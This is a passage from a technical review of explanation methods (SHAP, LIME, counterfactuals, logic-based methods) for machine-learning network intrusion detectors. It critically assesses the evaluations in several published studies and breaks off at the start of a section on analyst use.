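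Labels can also be used to set the threshold. A team can set it without examples of attacks, for instance at the level that 5% of normal training records exceed. On similar traffic, this produces about 500 false positives per 10,000 normal connections. Choosing a better threshold usually requires looking at known attacks.

In *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*, Roshan and Zafar (2021) used labels in both of these places and in a third. They trained an autoencoder on 150,000 of Monday's flows and applied KernelSHAP to its total error on attack records. They then trained a new autoencoder on only the 30 of 78 features with the largest shares. The test data were 97,718 normal flows and 40,000 flows from Friday's distributed denial-of-service attack.

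| Features used | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 | 0.819 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 39, after removing strongly correlated ones | 0.843 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 30, chosen with SHAP | 0.969 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Roshan and Zafar describe their feature selection as working without a class label, but they had to know which records were attacks before they could run SHAP on them. Those records apparently came from the test data, so the 30 features were chosen to suit the same attack that the new detector had to find. They also picked each threshold by its results on the labelled test data, which inflates the precision and recall but doesn't affect the AUC, because the AUC covers all thresholds. It would be fairer to choose the features using one type of attack and measure detection on another.

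Research on unsupervised detectors outside network security can also use labels. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) applies Shapley values to the reconstruction error of nuclear reactor signals, and compares possible alarm thresholds against the true labels. "Unsupervised" describes how such a detector learned, so a reader still has to check whether its makers used labels to tune or test it.

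### The nearest record the detector accepts

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, argue that an explanation for such a detector should say why a record doesn't count as normal, because the detector has learned nothing about attacks. They search for the closest record x* that the detector accepts and present its differences from the alert's record x as the explanation. The search minimises

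‖x* − x‖₂ + λ‖x* − x‖₀

on the condition that the reconstruction error of x* is below the threshold and every scaled feature stays between 0 and 1. The first term is the ordinary distance, and the second counts the changed features. A count has no useful gradient, so after each gradient step the program resets all but the most influential feature to their original values. At the end it keeps a fixed number of changes, such as five.

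This method resembles the search for a correcting change, but it uses the alarm threshold instead of a class boundary and needs no label for the alert. It has the same weakness with categories, because it treats them as continuous and converts them back only at the end. For the monitoring tool, the smallest single-feature change that brings the error below 1 is to raise the login flag to 0.27. Rounding returns the flag to 0, which restores the original record, so the alert remains. If the flag must be 0 or 1 throughout the search, the smallest change is to lower the connection count from 0.9 to 0.59.

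The paper's most convincing result is that its explanations revealed a software fault. Han and colleagues applied their method to Kitsune, a detector that combines several autoencoders and uses more than 100 statistics about each packet. Some of its false positives had enormous reconstruction errors. The explanations pointed to correlation features with values around 10²⁸, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The feature-extraction code had used an approximation that produced these values. Computing the exact values cut the false positives from 1,556 to 79 and lost only 121 of 66,597 correct alerts. An engineer could have recognised this fault from the explanation alone, without knowing whether the traffic was an attack.

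In their other examples, the explanations for a network scan and for remote commands to an infected machine look sensible, but these are a weaker test because the expert already knew what the traffic was.

### When the traffic changes

A detector trained only on normal traffic doesn't become outdated when attackers change their methods, as a later paper by Han, Wang and colleagues points out. But it can become outdated when normal traffic changes, which researchers call concept drift. For example, new backup software could trigger alerts every night until somebody retrains the detector.

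Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, look for records that fit none of the classes a detector knows, and they use the existing labels to do so. Their autoencoder learns from pairs of records as well as from single ones. If two records are at distance d in the compressed space, the extra penalty is d² when they have the same label and max(0, m − d)² when they don't, where m is a set margin. Each class therefore forms a tight cluster. A new record's score for a class is

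|d − median distance| / typical deviation,

where d is now its distance from the centre of the class, and the record counts as drifting if its score is above 3.5 for every class.

If a class has a median distance of 1 and a typical deviation of 0.2, a record at distance 3 scores 10 and counts as drifting, while one at 1.7 is on the limit. A record exactly at the centre scores 5, so it also counts as drifting unless another class accepts it. Ignoring distances below the median would fix this.

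The labels helped a great deal. On normal traffic and three attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Yang and colleagues left out one attack at a time during training and then tried to detect it. Their method's average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for a plain autoencoder that did not use the labels. They assume that the training labels are correct, which is risky for this dataset.

To explain a drifting record, CADE replaces some of its values with those of a typical training record from the nearest class, and looks for a small set of replacements that brings it much closer to that class's centre. For the Infiltration attack, replacing about 16 of the 83 features cut the average distance from 11.7 to 2.3. But only 1.4% of the altered records came close enough to count as members of the class, compared with 98% in a test on Android malware. On this network traffic, the explanation therefore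 shows what makes a record distant, but rarely what would make the detector accept it.

*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) argues that a separate autoencoder can overlook patterns the classifier depends on. *Thwarting Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* (2024) instead identifies the affected features after the detector's performance falls. This ties the explanation to a real problem, but detecting the fall requires labeled recent traffic.

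### Making a few labels go further

A team that starts with no labels will collect some as analysts investigate alerts. DeepAID includes a tool, Distiller, that stores an analyst's verdict with the explanation of the alert. It divides each feature's possible change into 20 intervals and records which intervals occurred, in order of importance. When a new alert has a similar explanation, Distiller suggests the same verdict.

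In an example by Han and colleagues, an analyst marks one alert as "scanning". A second alert shares one of its three explanatory features with the first, so it matches "scanning" with a score of 0.33. After the analyst marks the second alert as "port scan", each alert matches its own verdict with a score of 0.83. The scores are below 1 because the shared feature is now linked to both verdicts.

Distiller was tested with dataset labels in place of analysts' verdicts, using 200 examples of each attack class. With five classes and 15 features per explanation, it reached an F1 score of 0.98 on new records, compared with 0.69 for a random forest and 0.86 for a neural network trained on the same examples. With ten classes, Distiller scored 0.90, the random forest 0.76 and the neural network 0.82. In another test, marking ten false positives as normal reduced the false alarm rate from about 8%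 to 2.2% or less.

These results are impressive for so few labels, but they depend on simulated verdicts that were all correct. Real analysts make mistakes and disagree, and Distiller would repeat a wrong verdict for every similar alert. Shorter explanations also made Distiller less reliable. With ten known classes, it recognised 98% of attacks from an unfamiliar class when explanations had 15 features, but only 52% when they had five, which is about as many as an analyst would want to read.

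A team can also choose which records to label. In a test by Yang and colleagues, an Android malware classifier's F1 score had dropped to 0.70 on newer apps. Labelling the 100 apps that the drift detector CADE ranked as drifting most, then retraining the classifier, raised the score to 0.91. Using 100 apps chosen by Transcend, another drift detector, raised it only to 0.71. It is unknown whether the gain would be as large for network traffic. Apps are also easier to label afterwards than traffic, because the analyst still has the file.

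### Feeding SHAP values to a second detector

Barnard, Marchetti and DaSilva (2022), in *Robust Network Intrusion Detection through Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use an autoencoder to find unusual SHAP explanations of a supervised detector's predictions. They trained an XGBoost classifier on NSL-KDD and computed 41 SHAP values for each record with interventional TreeSHAP. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct these sets of values. It flags a record as new if its reconstruction error exceeds that of 95% of the training records. The idea is that an unfamiliar attack will produce an unusual combination of SHAP values, even if the classifier wrongly labels it normal.

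The training data has 23 types of attack, and the test data adds 17 more. The results below count every record flagged by either detector as an attack.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, all attacks | 79.2% | 65.6% | 96.8% |
| Autoencoder alone, new attacks only | 78.5% | 89.4% | 43.0% |
| Both together, all attacks | 93.3% | 97.8% | 91.1% |

The gain in recall is large, but these figures also imply that the share of normal records flagged rose from about 3% to about 13%. More than half of the test records are attacks, which hides the effect of these false alarms. If attacks made up 1% of traffic, about 93% of the combined system's alerts would be false, compared with 81% for the classifier alone. Barnard and colleagues suggest that known attacks might get an automatic response and that analysts examine records that are unusual but not classified as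 attacks. On a busy network, there would be a very large number of records to examine.

It is also unclear how much the SHAP values contributed. Barnard and colleagues supported their use by plotting the training data in two dimensions, where normal and malicious records overlapped in the raw features but separated clearly in the SHAP values. Some separation is expected because each record's SHAP values add up to the classifier's output minus a constant, and the classifier had learned to separate these same records. A better test would be to train the same autoencoder on the raw features and compare the results.

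*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) later used the same idea to distinguish clean traffic from traffic that an attacker has altered to evade detection, with SHAP values as "fingerprints". In both uses, the second detector needs no new labels, but it depends on the labels used to train the first.

### Unusual or malicious

Without attack labels, a detector cannot learn which departures from normal traffic are dangerous. In the small autoencoder, a flood with c = 1, e = 1 and no login has an error of 1.70, not much above the monitoring tool's 1.49. The supervised detector scored the flood 4 and the tool 1.1, because its weights make SYN errors strong evidence of an attack. If an attacker logs in with a stolen password and behaves like an ordinary user, with c = 0.2, e = 0.05 and l = 1, the autoencoder's error is only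 0.04, so the team gets neither an alert nor an explanation.

In exchange, the team can detect attacks that nobody has labelled yet, and mistakes in old attack labels can't distort the explanations. But it can't name an attack from the detector's output, compare an alert with confirmed false positives, or measure how many attacks the detector misses.

An explanation can't replace the knowledge that labels would provide. *An Efficient Unsupervised Federated Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2026), which covers internet-connected devices, notes that meaningful SHAP explanations were particularly hard to obtain because training mainly aimed to minimise the anomaly detection loss. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns investigators that SHAP values can support a conclusion but can't prove malicious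 intent. This limit also applies to supervised detectors.

A team that has confirmed the monitoring tool is harmless should attach that verdict to the machine and its schedule. Distiller attaches verdicts only to explanations, so it would also mark an attacker's scan as harmless if the scan produced the same record.

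## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

Distiller reuses an analyst's verdict when two explanations match, which makes sense only if the explanations are faithful and stable. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the detector computes, and stable if it stays much the same when nothing important has changed. A program that attributed every alert to the connection count would be perfectly stable even if the detector ignored that count, so each property needs its own tests.

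*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2020) brought such tests into security research by comparing six methods on malware and program code. According to the summary in *Agree to Disagree* (Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2024), methods that used the neural network's internals did best. The six methods also picked different features, so a team couldn't choose one for convenience alone. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) adapted the tests to intrusion detectors.

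| Test | What it compares | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | The shares, and the change in output when features are replaced | None, or true classes if the measure is accuracy |
| Repeated runs | Several explanations of one record | None |
| Small input changes | Explanations of nearly identical records | None |
| Agreement | Explanations from different methods | None |
| Shuffled labels | Explanations of the detector and of a copy trained on random labels | The training labels |
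| Analyst comparison | The leading features, and those that analysts would use | Analyst-marked features |

### Removing features

If an explanation is right, replacing the features with large shares should change the output more than replacing the others. The faithfulness correlation checks this on many random sets of features B:

corr [ sum of φᵢ for i in B, f(x) − f(x_B) ].

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, f is the detector's output, and x_B is the record x with the features in B replaced by baseline values. A result of 1 means the shares predict the changes perfectly, and 0 means they don't help predict them.

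The result depends on the baseline. With the mixed background, the monitoring tool's SHAP shares were +0.8 for the connection count c, −0.6 for the SYN errors e and +0.5 for the login flag l. If we replace one feature at a time with its background average, the detector's score falls by exactly that feature's share, so the correlation is 1. If we use zeros instead, the score falls by 1.8, 0.3 and 0, and the correlation drops to 0.54. The shares are the same and equally correct in both tests, so a low correlation may mean only that the explanation and the test used different baselines. Replacing features separately can also create records that no network could produce, and the detector's output on those may be erratic.

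Arreche and Abdallah leave out the top 5, 10, 25, 50 and 70 features in turn and measure how far accuracy falls. If the detector stays fixed, this tests the explanation. If a new detector is trained on the remaining features, it tests how much information they carry, because the new detector can use a near-duplicate of a removed feature, such as the second SYN error rate in NSL-KDD.

Results from El-Mahmoud and colleagues show that such retraining may reveal little. They removed features according to 16 rankings and selection methods, then trained new classifiers on the rest. With a simple chi-squared test, which uses no explanation, they could drop 81% of the features with a median loss of 0.9 points in F1 score. With SHAP values from a neural network, they could drop 87% with a loss of 1.9 points. When most features are dispensable, retraining can expose a very poor ranking but can hardly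 distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

Arreche and Abdallah also use a test they call completeness. They vary the top feature across its range in steps of 0.1, then the next feature, until the detector assigns the record a different class, and they count the records for which this happens. Changing enough features in any order will often change the class, so the count means little unless a random order changes the class of clearly fewer records.

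### Running the explanation again

LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same record can give different answers. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap between the lists of leading features, A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Arreche and Abdallah instead divide the number of features that appear in all three runs by the length of the list. For two lists of ten features with seven in common, the Jaccard overlap is 7/13, or 0.54, while dividing by the length gives 0.70. Stability scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

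This test is good for checking whether KernelSHAP has used enough samples. It is uninformative for methods without random sampling, such as TreeSHAP, which automatically score 1. A low score can also make the problem look worse than it is. If the tenth and eleventh features have almost equal shares, they will keep swapping places even though their shares barely change, so comparing the shares as well as the lists is useful.

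The detector has to stay the same between runs. If an engineer retrains it with a new random seed, the new detector may use different features, and a faithful explanation should then change.

### Changing the record slightly

An analyst would reasonably expect two nearly identical alerts to have similar explanations. Maximum sensitivity measures the worst exception:

max ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖,

taken over all records z that lie within a distance r of x and get the same class from the detector. Lower is better, but zero isn't the ideal. In the small detector, raising c by 0.05 raises its SHAP share by 0.1, as it should. A random forest can jump from a probability of 0.6 to 0.9 when one value crosses a threshold, without changing the class, and a faithful explanation has to jump too.

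The measure also depends on the size of the shares. Halving every share halves the sensitivity, and an explanation of all zeros gets a perfect score. Evaluators should therefore put the methods on a common scale before comparing them. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so good results on small accidental changes don't guarantee that an explanation will withstand an adversary.

### Comparing one method with another

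Two methods can give different reasons for the same decision and both be right. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*. A model adds 0.9 to its score if traffic density is above 7, and adds 0.1 times a measure of recent attacks. A method based on gradients measures the effect of tiny changes. At a density of 8, a tiny change in density has no effect on the score, so this method ranks recent attacks as the most important feature. Another method makes a larger change by replacing the density with a typical low value, which lowers the score by 0.9, so it ranks density first.

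Dietz and colleagues measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. They trained five kinds of detector on three datasets and applied six explanation methods, which made 18 workable combinations. Every detector used ten features and had an F1 score above 0.96. The researchers explained 1,000 random test records from each dataset and compared the results with chance. Two random lists of five features out of ten share 5 × 5/10 = 2.5 features on average. Counting down from the top, such lists have an average of only 0.113 matching features before the first mismatch.

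Most pairs of explanation methods matched or beat chance on the unordered lists of top features. In many cases, though, they did worse than chance on the order, and they often disagreed on the top feature. On CIDDS-001, a dataset of NetFlow records, SHAP and LIME tended to agree, as did the gradient-based methods. Between these two groups, the signs of the features' shares often matched less than a third of the time. Dietz and colleagues use a third as the chance level because a share can be positive, negative or zero. Exact zeros are probably rare for some methods, which would put the true chance level nearer to a half and make the disagreement look worse.

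Some of this gap may come from the reference values. Gradient-based methods often compare a record with an all-zero one, so any feature that is zero in the alert gets no share of the attribution. Half a dozen of the CIDDS-001 features are TCP flags, which are often zero. SHAP, by contrast, can give an absent flag a large share.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues report an even starker case. They applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network, trained on NSL-KDD, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

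ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1. The result was −0.137. Since the detector was the same, the disagreement came from the methods and their settings. But the correlation can't show which method was wrong. Even the monitoring tool's two sets of SHAP values, one for each background, have a rank correlation of only 0.5 when we order the features by the size of their shares, and both sets are correct.

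High agreement between explanation methods needs the same caution. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.9 between their versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference record to the alert. Both versions were applied to the same network and used the same rule for selecting the reference record, so they could easily share a mistake.

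Near-duplicate features are another likely cause of disagreement, because two methods may each pick a different copy. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *I Choose You*, tested whether removing the duplicates helps. They reduced each dataset to ten features in six ways, trained detectors on the reduced data, and compared LIME with SHAP. On artificial data with exact copies, keeping one feature from each correlated group clearly raised agreement. On real intrusion data the gains were modest, and agreement sometimes fell. Cutting CIC-IDS2017 from about 70 features to ten helped only a little, and the selection that most improved a neural network's explanations also lowered the network's F1 score by about 5%.

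In one of their artificial experiments, Dietz and colleagues chose ten features at random. This produced the best agreement between the two methods on the order of the features, perhaps because the random choice often included only one useful feature, which both methods could easily rank first. But it also made the detector much less accurate, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a goal.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

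Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a different kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For an intrusion detector it would work like this:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training records, so that they no longer have anything to do with the traffic.
2. Train a copy of the detector until it fits the shuffled labels.
3. Explain the same records with the original and the copy, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of shares.

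One way to test an explanation method is to train a copy of the detector on randomly shuffled labels, so that the copy memorises noise. If the copy's explanations look like the original's, the method isn't showing what the detector learned. In image recognition, Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same picture for both models, because they mostly traced the edges of objects.

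Passing the shuffled-label test is weak evidence, since a program that printed random numbers would also pass. A method can also fail the test while working properly. With a linear detector, shuffling the labels changes the weights but not how far each feature's value is from its background average. A feature whose value is close to that average therefore gets a small attribution whether the detector was trained on real or shuffled labels, and this can make the two rankings correlated. It would be fairer to compare that correlation with the correlation between the rankings from two detectors trained on different shuffles.

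The copy trained on random labels must also be able to memorise them. A linear detector can't fit thousands of random labels, so its weights end up near zero and the order of its shares is meaningless. A second test from Adebayo and colleagues avoids this problem by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones. None of the intrusion studies in this section ran either test, although the second requires no extra training.

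### What analysts would look at

The Tallinn study by Kalakoti and colleagues includes a list of features from the analysts who handle the alerts, which is rare in this field. The analysts named five: the signature's number, how often it matches per day, the alert group's overall similarity to others, the similarity of its signature number, and the SCAS column. The researchers' recurrent neural network misclassified 15 of 4,000 labelled test groups, and they explained 2,000 of its decisions with four methods.

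They used two scores for the match with the analysts' list. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the analysts' five features that appear among the explanation's top five. Mass accuracy is meant to be the fraction of the total credit that goes to those features:

(sum of φᵢ over the analysts' features) / (sum of φᵢ over all features).

| | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
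| Faithfulness correlation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity | 60% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.0008 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Mass accuracy, mean | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Mass accuracy, standard deviation | 9.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 25.3 |

DeepLIFT has the best average in every row except the last, which measures spread. The two measures of faithfulness rank the other methods differently. LIME comes second on the correlation and last on monotonicity, which measures whether the model's probability rises as features are added in order of importance. Integrated Gradients comes last on the correlation and second on monotonicity.

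The gap between SHAP and DeepLIFT is odd, because Kalakoti and colleagues computed their SHAP values with DeepExplainer, a program that builds on DeepLIFT and averages over background records. Arreche and Abdallah used the same program and called the results DeepLIFT. The difference between 0.40 and 0.76 may therefore come largely from the background records and other settings. If the removal test used the same baseline as DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT had an advantage, as the monitoring tool's example showed. That advantage can't explain all the results, because Integrated Gradients also compares each record with a single baseline and did worst.

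Other studies have ranked the methods differently. On neural networks, El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured an average faithfulness of 0.63 for SHAP and 0.51 for DeepLIFT, the reverse of the Tallinn ranking. A team should test the methods on its own detector rather than choose one because it scored best elsewhere.

The last row of the table shows a fault in the mass accuracy. A fraction lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the reported 25 is impossible. The denominator is probably the cause, because it adds positive and negative shares, which cancel. The monitoring tool's shares add up to 0.7, so if an analyst had marked only the connection count, the mass accuracy would be 0.8/0.7, or 114%. If the login's share were −0.19 instead of +0.5, the total would be 0.01 and the mass accuracy would be 80.

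Totals this small may well be common in the Tallinn data. In the example that Kalakoti and colleagues print, SHAP's base value is about 0.025. With that base, the shares for an alert with a near-zero probability of being important add up to about −0.025, however large the individual shares are. Using absolute values in both sums would fix the formula. With the current formula, DeepLIFT's mean of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.57, so the means are too imprecise to rank the methods.

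Rank accuracy doesn't have this problem. A score of 0.68 means that DeepLIFT's list included 3.4 of the analysts' five features on average, while SHAP's included 2.4. With about 40 input features, a random list would include 0.6, so all four methods did far better than chance.

Kalakoti and colleagues treat agreement with the analysts as validation of the explanations, but this check has the same weakness as comparing explanations with an attack's known traits. A program that ignored the detector could score perfectly, and a faithful explanation could score badly, because the score measures the detector and the explanation together. Once other tests have shown that an explanation is faithful, a poor match suggests that the detector has learned something the analysts wouldn't accept as a reason.

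El-Mahmoud and colleagues made a similar comparison on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using lists of six to eight features that ought to matter for each type of attack. They counted how many of these appeared among an explanation's top 15. The best method for each attack included between 40% and 63% of the listed features, and the best method varied by attack. Their own version of LIME averaged 6%, while 15 features chosen at random from the roughly 80 available would include about 19%.

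### Keeping the explanation inside the network's rules

KernelSHAP's hybrid records can combine UDP with a TCP flag, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues designed their protocol-aware methods to prevent this. They first define a rule-valid set of all records that obey a stated list of rules. Some rules limit single values, such as requiring that a duration not be negative. Others require one value to be at least as large as another (the longest packet can't be shorter than the average one), set TCP flags to zero for other protocols, or calculate one feature from others.

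They then prove that if an explanation method queries the detector only on rule-valid records, it must give the same explanation for any two detectors whose outputs match on all such records. For methods that use gradients, the detectors' gradients must match too. A method that also queries the detector on rule-breaking records can explain two detectors differently even when they behave identically on all rule-valid traffic.

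For example, suppose we add the term 5us to a detector's score, where u is 1 for UDP traffic and s is 1 if the record has a SYN flag. No real UDP record has a SYN flag, so the term is always 0 on real traffic. Now take a UDP alert and a TCP background record with a SYN flag. When KernelSHAP keeps u from the alert and copies s from the background, it creates a UDP record with a SYN flag, and the term raises the score by 5. The term then adds 2.5 to the SHAP value of u and subtracts 2.5 from that of s, although it never affects the score of real traffic. If a program clears the flag before the detector scores the mixed record, the term changes neither SHAP value.

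The theorem guarantees consistency but not correctness, since a program that gave every feature the same share would satisfy it. Repairing a hybrid can also change features that SHAP is supposed to leave unchanged, so the result measures something slightly different from ordinary SHAP.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested their versions of four methods, including LIME, on four datasets, with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost as detectors. Ordinary LIME had a perfect repeatability of 1.0 in six of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset. With rule-valid samples, average repeatability fell to 0.575 in those six and rose from 0.31 to 0.58 in the other six, so the new version was, on average, about equally repeatable in both groups.

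A perfect score is surprising for a method that draws random samples. A few features may have dominated every list, or the runs may have shared a random seed. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the seeds or the length of the lists, so it is hard to tell whether the drop in the score revealed instability or only reflects different settings. The new version both changes how LIME draws its samples and repairs them, and no experiment separates the two effects.

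LIME's faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. In four of these it went from positive to negative, which would mean that features with larger shares had less effect on the output. The average fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for the neural networks but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for the random forests. However, the test replaced features with their averages without repairing the resulting records, so it may have used the detector's behaviour on rule-breaking records to assess explanations built on rule-valid ones. These figures show that the choice of records can reverse a conclusion about faithfulness, but they don't show which version of LIME is more faithful.

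The researchers also altered records to mislead the neural network, repaired them, and compared the explanations before and after. A similarity of 1 means that the shares point in the same direction, and 0 that they are unrelated. With the new versions, the average similarity over several sizes of alteration rose from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for Integrated Gradients. It fell from 0.22 to 0.12 for SHAP and from 0.15 to 0.13 for LIME. The two methods that improved were those whose queries the program doesn't repair. The new version of DeepLIFT differs only in its reference record, which is taken from near the decision boundary.

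High similarity isn't obviously good here, either. After a medium-sized change, the detector misclassified half of the records it had previously classified correctly, so the explanations of those records ought to change.

The study has other gaps. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure how often the ordinary methods break the rules, and they don't publish the exact rules for each dataset or any measure of uncertainty. Only LIME and KernelSHAP get the full repair, while TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP get just a background of normal traffic. A record that follows the rules can still be one that no real connection would produce, because the rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. The new versions are also slower. For XGBoost, the average time for SHAP rose from 0.1 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so explaining the 1,080 alerts in the earlier base-rate example would take 36 minutes instead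 of a tenth of a second.

### Values that guarantee the alert

VoTE-XAI, the logic-based method that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared with SHAP, needs no removal test because it proves its explanations correct. It starts with all the feature values in the alert and tries to drop them one at a time. It drops a value only if the detector would still raise the alert for every possible combination of values of that feature and those already dropped. The remaining values are enough to guarantee the alert, and dropping any one of them would lose that guarantee.

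VoTE-XAI works on tree ensembles, but the small detector can illustrate the idea. Its score is 2c + 3e − l − 1, where c and e range from 0 to 1. For the monitoring tool, c = 0.9 alone doesn't guarantee a positive score, because a record with no SYN errors and a login would score −0.2. Adding l = 0 guarantees a score of at least 0.8, while adding e = 0.1 instead guarantees at least 0.1. The two minimal explanations are therefore {c, l} and {c, e}, and the order in which the program tries to drop the values determines which one it finds.

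With the mixed background, SHAP counted the tool's SYN errors as evidence against an attack. In the logical explanation {c, e}, the same errors help guarantee the alert. Both results are correct, because SHAP compares the tool's value of 0.1 with an average of 0.3, while the logical method compares it with the lowest possible value, 0.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explained 268 correct alerts from XGBoost detectors with between 83 and 478 features. They found that VoTE-XAI's explanations were shorter than SHAP's, but this result is favoured by their counting, which included only the features in one minimal set for VoTE-XAI but every feature with a positive contribution, however small, for SHAP. They also measured stability differently for the two methods. A fairer comparison would cut SHAP's list to the same length and test whether the remaining feature values also guarantee the alert.

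The guarantee covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, so it is stronger than an analyst needs. As a result, the explanation may include a value only to rule out records that could never occur. Restricting the proof to records that satisfy the validity rules could shorten some explanations.

### Do feature rankings have any practical use?

Subasi and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations have "no tangible practical value" for security experts, and that researchers should turn to other approaches, such as counterfactuals.

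They trained linear classifiers, decision trees and small neural networks on two datasets, 5G-NIDD and the UDP-Lag part of CIC-DDoS2019. They ranked the features with SHAP, with the models' own weights, and by shuffling each feature's values. On UDP-Lag, the top features changed with the random seed. For the neural network, they also changed with the batch size, the split between training and test data, and the training algorithm. These changes to the network's training changed the standard performance measures by no more than 0.1%.

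All these changes involved training a new model. UDP-Lag has 77 features, of which 30 are almost perfectly correlated with at least one other, and only 0.6% of its records are normal traffic. Many different models can do well on such data, and if two of them use different features, faithful explanations of them must differ. The explanations may therefore have been right about each model, but the experiment shows that an engineer shouldn't treat one model's top three features as facts about the attack.

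Subasi and colleagues also trained new decision trees on only the top three features from another model or method. They called a set of features transferable if the new tree's predictions correlated at 0.95 or higher with the true classes. One of five sets met this threshold on 5G-NIDD, and four of eleven did on UDP-Lag. This tests whether three features are enough for a different model, which no explanation method guarantees.

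Their own results also contain a good argument for feature rankings. On 5G-NIDD, one feature, *Seq*, was at or near the top for every type of model. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, who used the same dataset, describe *Seq* as the flow's sequence number and list it, along with the flow's start time, among the most meaningful features for both SHAP and VoTE-XAI. A sequence number records the order in which flows were captured and gives little information about their contents. The models had probably learned when the attacks took place, a shortcut that would fail on a live network. An engineer who saw that ranking would have good reason to retrain the detector without *Seq*.

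Rankings are harder to defend as help with a single alert. Subasi and colleagues ask what an analyst should do after learning that the minimum idle time was important, and a list of feature names can't be used to answer that question. User studies are needed to find out whether analysts still work better with such lists.

The recommendation to use counterfactuals instead has no support in the experiments, because Subasi and colleagues didn't test any. Retraining can change counterfactuals just as easily. Suppose it changes the small detector's login weight from −1 to −2. The monitoring tool still scores 1.1 and still raises an alert. With the old weight, adding a login would lower the score to 0.1, and the alert would remain. With the new weight, it would lower the score to −0.9 and stop the alert. The explanation "The tool would not have raised an alert if it had logged in" is therefore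 true only of the retrained detector.

An analyst can check a counterfactual with a single query to the detector. This is a reason to prefer counterfactuals when the question is what would have changed a decision, though they can still describe impossible traffic or differ between runs.

A team can also avoid the question of faithfulness by using a detector that people can read, such as a decision tree, because the path through a tree is exactly what the tree computes. Subasi and colleagues found that decision trees did about as well as neural networks on both datasets, and Dietz and colleagues ended their 2025 study by calling for more emphasis on interpretable models. But the trees also changed with the random seed, and a tree that splits on *Seq* is useless on another network even though it is easy to read.

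### Questions that shares can't answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more basic limit on methods with the efficiency and linearity properties, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions about a model's behaviour, including whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

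A feature's SHAP value can be correct without telling an analyst which way the score would move if the feature changed slightly. Suppose two detectors use only the connection count, c. The first has the score 2c. The second has the same score as the first at c = 0.2 and c = 0.9, but its score peaks at c = 0.8 and then falls. If the background value is 0.2 and the alert has c = 0.9, the SHAP value of c is +1.4 for both detectors, because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the alert's score and the background score. Lowering c slightly from 0.9 reduces the first detector's score but raises the second's.

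SHAP values can still be informative despite the theorem. For a detector known to be linear, the share and the background average together give the weight, which answers the question. The problem arises when people read a share as a prediction about a change that the SHAP calculation didn't include. None of the six tests removes this problem, because the shares in this example are exact.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the question and then testing it directly on the model. An analyst who wants to know whether the monitoring tool would still raise an alert with 10% fewer connections can find out with one query. At c = 0.81, the small detector's score is 0.92, so the alert would remain.

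## Finding out whether explanations help security analysts

An analyst who opens an alert has to decide whether it is real and, if so, how urgent it is. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which software combines and ranks alerts from several detectors. People then triage them, confirm the real ones and deal with the consequences. In recent experiments, people spent between 17 seconds and three minutes on each alert. At that rate, one person would need between 5 and 56 hours to get through the 1,080 alerts in the earlier base-rate example.

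### The monitoring tool's alert in plain words

A SHAP plot ranks flow statistics, and a counterfactual lists changed values. For the monitoring tool, the SHAP shares measured against normal traffic were +1.4 for c, +0.8 for l and +0.15 for e. Lowering c from 0.9 to 0.3 would have stopped the alert. To put this into an analyst's terms, suppose c = 1 stands for 100 connections in two seconds.

| Analyst's question | Answer |
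|---|---|
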